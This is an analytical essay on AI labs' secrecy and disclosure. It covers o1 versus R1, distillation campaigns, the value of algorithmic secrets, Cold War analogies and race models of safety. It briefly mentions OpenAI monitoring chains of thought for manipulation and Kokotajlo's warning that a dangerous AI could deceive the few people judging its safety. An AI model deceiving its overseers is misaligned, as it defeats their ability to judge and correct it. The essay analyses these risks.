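*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 13 AI developers disclosed each of 100 items about their main models. Twelve of the 13 published tests of what their models could do. Another 34 items covered training data, computing power, training methods and cost. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, three of the leading American developers, each disclosed at most 3 of these 34 items. Mistral and Midjourney disclosed none, and IBM disclosed all of them.

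The published capability levels are also hard to check. Only IBM and AI21 Labs released the code and prompts that outsiders need to repeat the tests. No company reported how much the test questions overlapped with its training data, so a high score may partly reflect training on those questions.

The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Changes to the index may explain much of the drop, because 55 of the 100 items were new and Wan and colleagues made others stricter. Individual cases are better evidence that developers became more secretive. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed how much computation it used in training, but in 2025 it did not. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and Google published its Gemini 2.5 report late.

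Developers hide their methods from others besides their rivals. Authors and publishers have sued several developers over training data, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion, so a list of sources could be useful to a plaintiff. Groves had similarly mixed motives when he kept the Manhattan Project secret from Congress as well as Germany. IBM probably loses less by being open about its methods than OpenAI would, since the model IBM described cost about $10 million to build and was not among the most capable.

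### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of a rival matching a model whose method was secret began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released an early version of o1. Before it answers, o1 writes out its intermediate steps in a long text called a chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of the problems in AIME, a competition for the best American high-school mathematicians, compared with 12 per cent for the company's earlier model GPT-4o.

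In the announcement, OpenAI also disclosed that o1 had learned through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which software scores a model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Graphs showed accuracy rising steadily with more of this training and with more computation on each answer. The company also published several complete chains of thought as examples. Rivals therefore knew which general approach had worked, what its results looked like, and that spending more on it would probably improve accuracy.

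OpenAI withheld o1's algorithm, the scoring method, the training problems and the details of the starting model. It showed users only summaries of the chains of thought. Its stated reasons included "competitive advantage" and a wish to monitor the reasoning for signs of manipulation without training the model to make that reasoning presentable. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, found it frustrating that customers paid for text they could not see.

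DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a preview of a reasoning model ten weeks after o1. On 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1, it published the finished model, R1, along with the model's weights and a paper on its training. The paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), first describes an experimental version, R1-Zero. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a language model it had already built and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers software could check. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek did not show the model worked solutions at this stage.

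For each problem, the algorithm has the model produce 16 answers and compares them with one another. Each answer gets an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 answers are correct and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero went through 10,400 such steps with 32 problems each, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and its chains of thought grew longer, although no one had instructed it to write longer ones.

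R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek started with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with training on selected outputs. It added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the model slightly less accurate. DeepSeek also reported that scoring each step of the reasoning and searching through a tree of partial solutions had not worked well for it. Outsiders had suspected that o1 used methods like these, so the report saved others trying to match o1 some experiments.

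| | o1, September 2024 | R1, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark scores** | Published | Published |
| **General approach** | Published | Published |
| **Algorithm and rewards** | Withheld | Published |
| **Training data** | Withheld | Described in part |
| **Chains of thought** | Summaries and a few full examples | Shown in full |
| **Weights** | Withheld | Published |

R1 matched o1's capability, but outsiders cannot tell whether DeepSeek had found OpenAI's method, because OpenAI did not publish it. DeepSeek had described its reinforcement learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared, so it did not need o1 to think of that part. The release of o1 mainly gave DeepSeek confidence that reinforcement learning was worth a large investment. Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind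 o1.

OpenAI also said at about the same time that it was reviewing evidence that DeepSeek "may have improperly distilled" its models (Liu, *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, 2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, said in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other capabilities from American models. They said DeepSeek had used the results to train R1 and V3, the model on which R1 was based.

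DeepSeek gave a partial answer in the supplement to the peer-reviewed version of its paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It said that it had not deliberately trained the starting model on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Outsiders cannot settle this factual dispute between DeepSeek and the American agencies without DeepSeek's training data. Even if the agencies are right, the reinforcement learning still looks like DeepSeek's own work, since the company published the procedure and could run it without any examples from o1. Copied outputs would more plausibly have improved the starting model.

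### Why a short lag does not prove a leak

The four months between o1 and R1 are a single case. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has estimated the general lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. It put the lag at about a year in November 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025. Epoch compared individual benchmarks for the first estimate and used an index that combines many benchmarks for the second, so the difference between the two figures is only a rough measure of how much open models caught up.

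Such figures compare levels, and a follower can reach a given level without learning the leader's methods. It may discover an equivalent method, as DeepSeek seems to have done, or use more computing power. *Is There "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) estimates the effect of computing power from 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Ten times as much training compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.79, which multiplies the ratio of right answers to wrong ones by about 2.2. A developer whose model scores 50 per cent could therefore expect about 69 per cent from ten times the compute and the same methods, a gain that someone who saw only the scores might attribute to a leak.

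Conversely, if a follower has stolen every method but cannot buy enough chips, its models will lag, and the leader may wrongly conclude that its secrets are safe. The measured gap also leaves out models that developers use internally and have not released, so the real lead may be longer.

### Distillation through a paid service

Anyone who sells access to a model sells its outputs, and a rival can train its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, as DeepSeek did with R1. Most leading providers forbid customers to use distillation to build competing models.

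Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of these exchanges, less than 1 per cent, to DeepSeek. But even a small collection can be useful in the later stages of training. For example, DeepSeek trained the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers. The number of exchanges therefore does not show how much each company benefited. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) likewise points out that the public accusations do not measure how much the Chinese AI sector as a whole relies on distillation.

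The same month, OpenAI sent a memo to a House of Representatives committee accusing DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. DeepSeek had not publicly responded when Liu reported on the dispute. The Chinese government has rejected the American claims and threatened countermeasures if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Critics have also accused the American companies of hypocrisy, and Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that these companies have themselves been accused of training on material they had no permission to use. Tom's Hardware also cites a report of distillation in the other direction, saying that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's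 Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

The accusers have a stake in the matter. Anthropic has long supported restrictions on chip exports to China, and it argued that the distillation campaigns strengthened the case for them because distillation on this scale needs advanced chips. That may be correct, but Anthropic would have found it awkward to concede that Chinese developers had caught up by using better methods and few chips.

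Distillation mostly transfers capability rather than method. A student model trained on a teacher model's outputs may come to answer similarly, but the outputs do not reveal how the teacher was trained. A company that relies on distillation therefore has to wait for the leader's next model before it can copy the next improvement. Chains of thought are a partial exception because they show a rival what the leader's training has taught the model to do. They are also worked solutions, which are valuable for training other models to reason. By hiding them, OpenAI protected some of its method as well as the model's capability.

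### Departing staff and theft

Staff who change employers take with them methods that no customer can extract from a model's outputs. Even without documents, they remember which details mattered. In 2021 former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic. California, where both companies are based, does not enforce agreements that bar workers from joining a competitor.

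Lawful hiring also avoids the distrust that Soviet spies met in Moscow, since an AI company chooses its recruits and can put them to work at once. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the philosopher Michael Polanyi's view that the greatest discoveries require the most tacit knowledge to choose the right problem. If he was right, the researchers who chose a laboratory's most successful projects would help a rival more than a full description of its last model. Nobody has measured how much of the narrowing gap between laboratories comes from such hiring, and companies have strong reasons not to disclose what their recruits told them.

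Thieves can take research notes, weights or industrial designs, and each would help a rival in a different way. In 2023 an intruder got into an internal forum where OpenAI staff discussed their research. According to press reports the next year, the intruder did not get into the systems where the company built its models. Such discussions can contain methods that will matter for unreleased models. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with taking confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres. Such files would help a rival train models on a larger scale.

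Stolen weights give the thief the model's capability, size and layout, but not its training data or the order of training. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them publicly. Meta had already published a paper on how it trained LLaMA, so the leak made the capability public after the method.

### How much a secret is worth

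Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *Lock Down the Labs* that AI laboratories should guard their algorithmic secrets far more closely. He thought that a lead of a few years in methods could be worth as much as a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. The results of Mertens and colleagues point the other way. When they compared the best model at the start of their period, Meta's Llama 2, with the best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the score on MMLU-Pro had risen from 30.2 to 84.6 per cent, or by 2.5 in log-odds. They attributed the change as follows:

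| Source of improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Methods shared across the industry | +0.7 |
| Methods particular to the company | +0.3 |
| Everything else about the two models | −1.3 |

On these figures, compute alone could account for the whole gain. GPT-4.5 used nearly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, according to an outside estimate, as OpenAI had not disclosed the amount. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates and still found that scale was the main factor at the frontier.

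Company methods mattered more for small models, where some developers needed only 1/61 as much compute as others to reach the same performance. Part of this advantage may come from distillation. The smallest model from a major developer to pass a modest threshold on the test was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training what remained on the larger model's outputs. The compute figure for Minitron seems to cover only that final training, so it makes Nvidia's method look more efficient than it was.

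The study probably understates the value of secrets at the frontier. It treats a company's methods as a fixed advantage, so a breakthrough that helps only one generation of models is counted under "everything else". It also treats compute as something a developer can buy more of, although running a training job on many thousands of chips without constant failures takes engineering that companies keep secret. And it leaves out reasoning models. The jump from 12 to 74 per cent on AIME came from a new method, and extra compute with OpenAI's old training method would have been a poor substitute. When Mertens and colleagues included ten reasoning models, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier, though still most of it.

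The two sides agree more closely on how fast methods improve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that shared progress made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last parts of their period, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart. That is roughly a factor of 3.4 a year, and Aschenbrenner assumed a little over 3. At 3.4 a year, a four-month lead in methods is equivalent to having about 1.5 times as much compute. A lead equivalent to ten times as much compute would have to be almost two years long, and one equivalent to a hundred times as much would have to be nearly four. Aschenbrenner's higher figures therefore depend on secrets lasting for years.

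The o1 case suggests that the general approach behind a major advance can become public within months, even if data and engineering details stay secret much longer. Better security would have prolonged OpenAI's advantage only if DeepSeek had depended on a leak, and there is little sign that it did for the reinforcement learning. This single case may not be typical, because DeepSeek had already published the right algorithm and had strong researchers, and OpenAI had told everyone which approach to take. A laboratory that released a similar model without mentioning reinforcement learning might have kept its advantage longer.

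If Aschenbrenner is right, spies should go after research notes, training recipes and the people who understand them, and a theft could save a rival years. If scale matters more, the same theft would save a few months at most, and spies would do better to steal finished weights or the designs of chips and data centres. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that if governments take over AI research and restrict the chip trade, spying on electrical engineering, materials science and manufacturing could become important. The known cases fit both predictions, since intruders and insiders have taken both research discussions and hardware files.

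More efficient methods can also make up for having fewer chips. A rival with a fifth of the leader's chips can match the leader if its methods are five times as efficient. Restricting a rival's chips therefore gives it a stronger reason to steal methods, so a government that relies on such restrictions needs its country's laboratories to keep their methods secret.

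## Why projects hide or show how far they have got

A project that shows its capability level gives rivals clues to its methods and a reason to look for the rest. Projects show it anyway when they want to influence someone, such as an enemy or an investor, and hide it when they fear how someone would react. In both cases they are assuming how other people will behave, and the assumption is sometimes wrong.

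### Motives for showing a level

A weapon can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union has built a machine that will destroy all life on earth if anyone attacks the country with nuclear weapons, but an American general attacks before the Soviet government has announced the machine. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) uses the film to show how secrecy can defeat a weapon's political purpose. A government that reveals a weapon to deter an enemy assumes that the enemy will believe the announcement and back down instead of building more weapons of its own.

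A leader may also show how far ahead it is in the hope that a rival will give up. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the rival, coming second is worth nothing, and competing costs 30. The rival competes only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 30 per cent, so a leader that can prove the chance is only 10 per cent can make it give up. But if coming second is worth 40, competing brings the rival 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 40 = 46 on average, which is more than it costs, so the rival carries on. After August 1945 the Soviet Union could no longer be first to build an atomic bomb, but it still wanted one. A leader that is only slightly ahead may even encourage a rival by showing that the contest is close.

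Rivals may also respond by spending money badly. In *Selective Disclosure*, the defence analyst Thomas Mahnken suggests that a state can reveal part of a capability to provoke competitors into building costly defences against something they only partly understand. According to War on the Rocks, the United States did this successfully against the Soviet Union by revealing its B-2 and F-117 stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union had other reasons to spend on air defence, so it is hard to know how much money these revelations wasted.

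AI companies publish scores partly because customers, investors and recruits cannot judge a model they know nothing about. The Manhattan Project had government funding, so it did not need publicity. A company could instead show its results to investors in private. Publishing them may also help its competitors raise money, because their investors learn that the technology works.

States that want allies have a similar motive, which can lead them to show whatever looks impressive. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships. Soviet designers crowded the upper decks with missiles, guns and antennae, while American designers put missiles inside the hull. Luttwak thought the American technology was far superior, but the Soviet ships looked stronger to most observers.

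### Motives for hiding a level

Projects often hide how far they have got because they expect rivals who find out to speed up. This assumes that the rivals have money or people to spare, since a rival already doing all it can will not go faster. Secrecy can also make a rival speed up if it assumes the worst, as the Allies did about the German bomb.

Some capabilities stop working once an opponent knows about them. In the 1960s the United States became very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. It kept this secret because the Soviet Union could respond by making its submarines quieter. When a spy ring revealed the tracking, the Soviet Union did respond, and Green and Long write that the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. But keeping such a capability secret has military drawbacks. Holmes points out that crews who never practise with a weapon in realistic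 conditions may use it poorly. Even in classified war games, many players are not cleared to know about the most secret systems and have to trust that they will work, which one American wargamer called "magic pixie dust".

A project may also fear that a rival will attack it before it is finished. Iraq began its hidden enrichment programme of the 1980s after Israel had bombed one of its reactors. The post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* raises the possibility that a state might start a war to stop a rival from being first to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hiding progress protects the leader if the rival would attack only after learning that it was about to lose the race, but makes an attack more likely if the rival would attack out of uncertainty.

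Finally, a project may want to escape oversight at home, as Groves did when he worried about Congress. The main objection to this is that it is illegitimate, because legislators are entitled to know what they are paying for. Secrecy also leaves fewer people to notice the project's mistakes.

### Fearon on why states cannot simply say how strong they are

Two states that knew each other's strength could often settle a dispute without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why they so often fail to share this information. In his example, two states are dividing $100. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side pays $20 in costs. With even chances, war is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any division that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from war, and no division of the $100 can give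 both that much.

More generally, let p be the first state's estimate of its own chance of winning and r the second state's estimate of its own. They can agree only if (100p − 20) + (100r − 20) is at most 100, that is, if p + r is at most 1.4. If the states pooled what they knew, their estimates would add up to 1 and they could find a deal.

One of Fearon's two reasons why states do not share what they know about their own strength is that both sides gain by bluffing. If a strong state can get a better deal by saying that it is strong, a weak state will say the same, so the other side learns nothing from the claim. A signal is informative only if a weaker state would not want to send it. States therefore signal strength by mobilising troops or building weapons, which costs money and can raise the risk of war. A nuclear test is an unusually good signal because a state without a bomb cannot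 carry one out.

The other reason is that revealing a strength can destroy it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at about even if it attacked immediately. If "almost certain" means a probability of 0.95, the two estimates add up to 1.45, just enough to rule out a deal in Fearon's example, though the real costs of the war were different. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Japan could not simply announce this, because Russia would not have believed it. It could have tried to persuade Russia by explaining its war plan, but the plan might then no longer have worked.

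Japan therefore could not convince others of its capability level without revealing its method. Fearon was more tentative about this second reason than about bluffing, and noted that nobody had yet worked out the theory behind it.

### Which capabilities are worth revealing

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) argues that a government deciding whether to reveal a secret military capability should consider whether it has other ways of doing the same job and how easily the opponent could counter the capability once it knew about it. Revealing a capability makes most sense when it is replaceable and hard to counter. Green and Long argue that governments in long peacetime rivalries do tend to decide this way.

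Two American cases from the early 1980s show why a state might hide one capability and reveal another. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called Canopy Wing for disrupting the Soviet command system, including its control of nuclear forces. The programme was unique, and the Soviet Union could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the United States kept it secret. In 1983, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration disclosed that it had been listening to Soviet air defence radio, to expose Soviet lies about the shooting. The United States had other ways to gather such intelligence. Changing the Soviet procedures would also have been expensive, and the air defence forces were likely to resist.

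Governments can sometimes avoid the choice by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s the United States let the Soviet Union learn that American stealth aircraft were hard to detect on radar, while apparently feeding Soviet intelligence false technical information. In 1988 the CIA concluded that knowledge of American stealth had helped the Soviet Union anticipate threats and perhaps direct its research, but the agency had no evidence of a working countermeasure. Holmes recommends this combination of level disclosure and method secrecy as a general approach. The evidence that the deception worked is thin. It comes largely from people who took part, and stealth would have been difficult to counter even with accurate information.

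In a technology race, rivals can copy a capability as well as counter it. *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) discusses this risk for clandestine weapons. An AI model that solves mathematics problems will still solve them after its developer publishes the scores, so the developer has little reason to fear countermeasures. It has more reason to fear that rivals will invest in the same approach.

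### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviet missile programme had extremely high priority and might already be on a "crash" basis. An internal CIA history (1975) dates the "missile gap" controversy from that estimate.

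Both Soviet achievements were real, but they did not show how many missiles the Soviet Union had or was going to build. CIA analysts (1961) explained that this was hard to estimate because large missiles were new to both countries, so nobody knew how long it took to deploy them in large numbers, and Soviet practice might differ from American practice. Khrushchev exploited the uncertainty by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

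*Are you really in a race?* (Haydn Belfield, 2022) retells the story from the memoirs of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, a research organisation that advised the Air Force. In 1958 Ellsberg read secret forecasts that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. He and his colleagues feared that a surprise attack could destroy most American bombers on the ground.

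The agencies cut their forecasts sharply in 1961, when photographs from the new Corona satellites added to the evidence from spies and intercepted communications. They made the revision in September, not in June as Belfield says, in a supplement to their June estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The supplement, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which the State Department later published, put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The agencies had positively identified three launch complexes, all still under construction.

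| Source | Period | Soviet ICBM force |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 1958, as Ellsberg recalled them | 1960–61 | Several hundred missiles |
| Air Force intelligence, September 1961 | Mid-1961 | About 50 launchers |
| Joint intelligence estimate, September 1961 | September 1961 | 10–25 launchers |
| Ellsberg's later account | 1961 | 4 missiles |

The often repeated figure of four missiles comes from Ellsberg, who placed them all at Plesetsk in northern Russia. In the September estimate, analysts suspected that Plesetsk was an operational site with as few as two launchers, or four or more, but they could not confirm it. They thought they had good coverage of just over half the areas where missiles were most likely to be, so they allowed for sites they had not found. The United States had about 40 ICBMs ready to fire. Its advantage was therefore ten to one on Ellsberg's count, and between 1.6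 and 4 to one on the official range of 10 to 25.

The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and kept to 50 launchers, partly because he took the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy as a sign that it must have a substantial force. This was weak evidence, because a state that is bluffing will also behave aggressively. Robert McNamara, who became Secretary of Defense in 1961, told the broadcaster WGBH that the Air Force had misinterpreted the data but had not meant to mislead anybody. In its own defense, the CIA maintained in a 1968 talking paper, *History of the 'Missile Gap'*, that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but that Soviet achievements had caused it.

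### What the error cost

Belfield thinks the mistaken fear brought forward the development and stockpiling of ICBMs by about five years. Five years is probably too long for the development, because by his own timeline the United States was already testing in June 1957, two months before the first successful Soviet flight. The fear more plausibly affected how many missiles the country bought and how quickly. By 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers underground, 656 launchers on submarines and about 600 long-range bombers. It kept more than 2,200 weapons on alert, and McNamara (1967) said in his "Mutual Deterrence" speech that 400 of them could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry.

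The missile gap cannot explain all of this, because the first Minuteman missiles entered service a year after the September estimate. McNamara's speech suggests another reason hiding a capability level leads to large forces. He said a defence planner had to assume the "worst plausible case". In September 1961 the forecasts for mid-1963 ranged from 75 Soviet launchers to the Air Force's 250. A planner who followed McNamara's rule would have prepared for 250, even if he thought 100 more likely. Soviet secrecy could therefore enlarge the American force even if nobody made a mistake.

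Khrushchev's bluff also harmed the Soviet Union. On 21 October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, gave a speech that let Moscow know the Americans had discovered the bluff. Belfield argues that this humiliated Khrushchev just after he had withdrawn an ultimatum over Germany. Khrushchev had announced the largest nuclear test in history on 17 October, four days before the speech, although Belfield argues that the test was a response to it. The speech is more plausibly connected with the Cuban missile crisis a year later. The Soviet Union had few missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory, but it had an estimated 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, which could reach American cities from Cuba.

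### Establishing whether there is a race

Belfield mainly advises making sure that a rival is racing before starting a costly programme to beat it. He treats the missile gap and the German bomb as similar cases, and fears that the United States could make the same mistake about a Chinese AI project. He suggests looking for researchers who stop publishing, and tracking government spending and the location and use of computer chips. He also warns that officials can use secrecy to prolong a false belief, though the government publicly corrected the belief in a missile gap a month after the September estimate.

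Readers replied that Belfield was judging with hindsight. Suppose a crash programme costs 1 and losing a race by failing to run one costs 20. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the rival is racing, doing nothing has an expected cost of 2, so the programme is worth running even though it will prove unnecessary nine times out of ten. Belfield accepts that the atomic scientists were arguably right to start work on what they knew. The same numbers support his advice. Anyone who could find out for certain beforehand whether the rival was racing would run the programme only one time in ten, reducing the expected cost from 1 to 0.1.

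His cases cannot show that overestimating a rival is the more common error, and he says he did not choose them for that purpose. Groves expected the Soviet bomb about 16 years later than it came. American estimates of Soviet missiles later became too low as well. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara expected 600 to 700 operational Soviet launchers in fiscal year 1968, more than the intelligence estimate of 514 to 582, and the Soviet Union soon passed even his figure.

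The missile gap is also a doubtful example of a race that did not exist. Belfield writes that the Soviet leadership decided against an ICBM build-up in 1958. According to the September estimate, however, the first Soviet missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and the leadership was waiting for a better one. American analysts still believed the leadership wanted several hundred launchers as soon as practicable. If they were right, the Soviet Union was competing, but on a slower schedule than the Americans had feared.

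Learning how far a rival has really got may not stop a programme. Most of the staff at Los Alamos kept working after the German threat had disappeared, and Belfield acknowledges that the United States did not slow its missile programme when the gap closed. Information about a rival is most useful before a government has built the factories and hired the people.

### Kokotajlo's case against secret AI development

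Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should keep their progress secret. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expected that openness would produce an intense race and that the winner would be a developer that neglected safety or used its AI to seize power. He explains why he changed his mind in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

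He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever the leading project announces. He also expects the Chinese government to learn what is happening by spying, even if the American public does not find out. He cites the Manhattan Project as a precedent, which Stalin knew about while most of Congress did not. If AGI developers repeat this, secrecy will do little to slow the rival and will mainly keep people at home who might have objected from finding out.

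He had also given too little weight to the danger that secrecy concentrates power. He estimated in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before its developer announced it, and he expected companies to try to keep AGI secret for longer. A few dozen people would judge whether the system was safe, and company leaders and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously. A dangerous system could deceive them, and even if they judged correctly, they would control a system that could help them take over the government. He had once hoped to avoid this by making sure that well-meaning people got to AGI first, but now thinks that even they would be tempted to abuse their position.

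Kokotajlo's compromise is to make capability levels public while keeping model weights away from terrorists. Once models reached agreed benchmark scores, companies would publish the best results of their internal systems. They would also publish a safety case, which argues that the system will not cause a disaster, and let employees criticise it openly. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models the companies used internally. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking them. He is less confident about these particular measures than about the dangers of secrecy.

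The strongest reply came from a commenter who pointed out that an American AI company's main competitors include other American companies, which do not spy as well as the Soviet Union did. These companies could learn something new from the disclosures. Published results would point them towards productive research and help them raise very large investments, and they could use access to the models to distil them. This challenges Kokotajlo's belief that rivals are already going as fast as they can, since a company short of money can speed up when its investors become more confident. The commenter added that the companies with the best security may also be the most careful about safety, in which case forced openness would harm them the most.

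Another commenter answered that people in the industry and their investors already know roughly what is going on. The wider public, however, lacks a credible source and can dismiss reports as hype. A rule that applied to every company could still do good if a closer race did not make the companies spend much less on safety. Nobody in the discussion could say how much faster the rivals would go.

The reply is a stronger objection to some of Kokotajlo's measures than to others. Ten thousand researchers with access to a model can collect outputs for distillation, even if the company monitors and limits their use. A table of scores reveals much less, though it would still show rivals that such results were possible, which might be enough to persuade their investors.

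## Models of how knowing rivals' levels changes the risk of a race

If projects can see one another's capability levels, a project that is far ahead learns that it can be careful and still win. Two projects that are close together learn that they are close, and may drop precautions to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) proposed the model of this problem that GAA partly relied on and that later writers have used as a starting point.

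### A race in which precautions cost speed

In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. The model would also fit other races for dangerous technology. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

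A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. A team can add at most 1 point to its score by abandoning all precautions. If µ is 10, capability decides most races, but if µ is 0.5, a team can make up for any gap in capability by taking fewer precautions. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

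### What the teams know

The result depends on what the teams know when they choose. With no information, a team does not know even its own capability. With private information, it knows its own capability but not its rivals'. With public information, it knows everyone's. For two teams, the equilibrium safety levels are:

- no information: both teams choose µ/(2e);
- private information: a team with capability c chooses c/(1 + e);
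- public information: the leader chooses d/e, where d is its lead in capability.

Where a formula gives more than 1, the team chooses complete safety. The no-information formula comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, x. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth es. It also raises the chance of disaster by x if the team wins, which happens half the time. The gain, xes/µ, equals the loss, x/2, when s is µ/(2e).

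Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the chance of a disaster in a race between two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities. Their formulas only partly support this. The no-information case is always the safest, but public levels can be safer than private ones when enmity and µ are both low, as in the last row. They acknowledge this exception in the body of the paper but not in the abstract.

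The comparison between private and public information is the useful one for a project deciding whether to hide its level, because a project that hides its results from a rival still knows them itself. In the no-information case, projects are ignorant about the technology itself. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI research in 2013 was close to this case, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.

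Private levels are safer at high µ because only weak teams cut safety sharply when they don't know their rival's level, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak. If levels are public, the winner is dangerous whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are strong. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak falls much faster than the chance that they are close together. With two teams, the risk falls roughly in proportion to 1/µ² when levels are private, but only 1/µ when they are public.

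Extra competitors raise the risk if teams have no information about capability levels or if levels are public. If levels are private, extra competitors can lower the risk, because a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With private levels, at e = 0.5 and µ = 6, the risk is 2.1 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

### When both teams can see the lead

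The formula for public levels follows from the rival's choice. Suppose the leader is ahead by d and chooses safety s. To overtake it, the rival must choose a safety level just below s − d, which is also its chance of success. If the rival lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e) on average. It therefore stays behind as long as s − d is at most s(1 − e), which means s is at most d/e. The leader chooses d/e, because more safety would lead the rival to overtake and less would add risk for no benefit.

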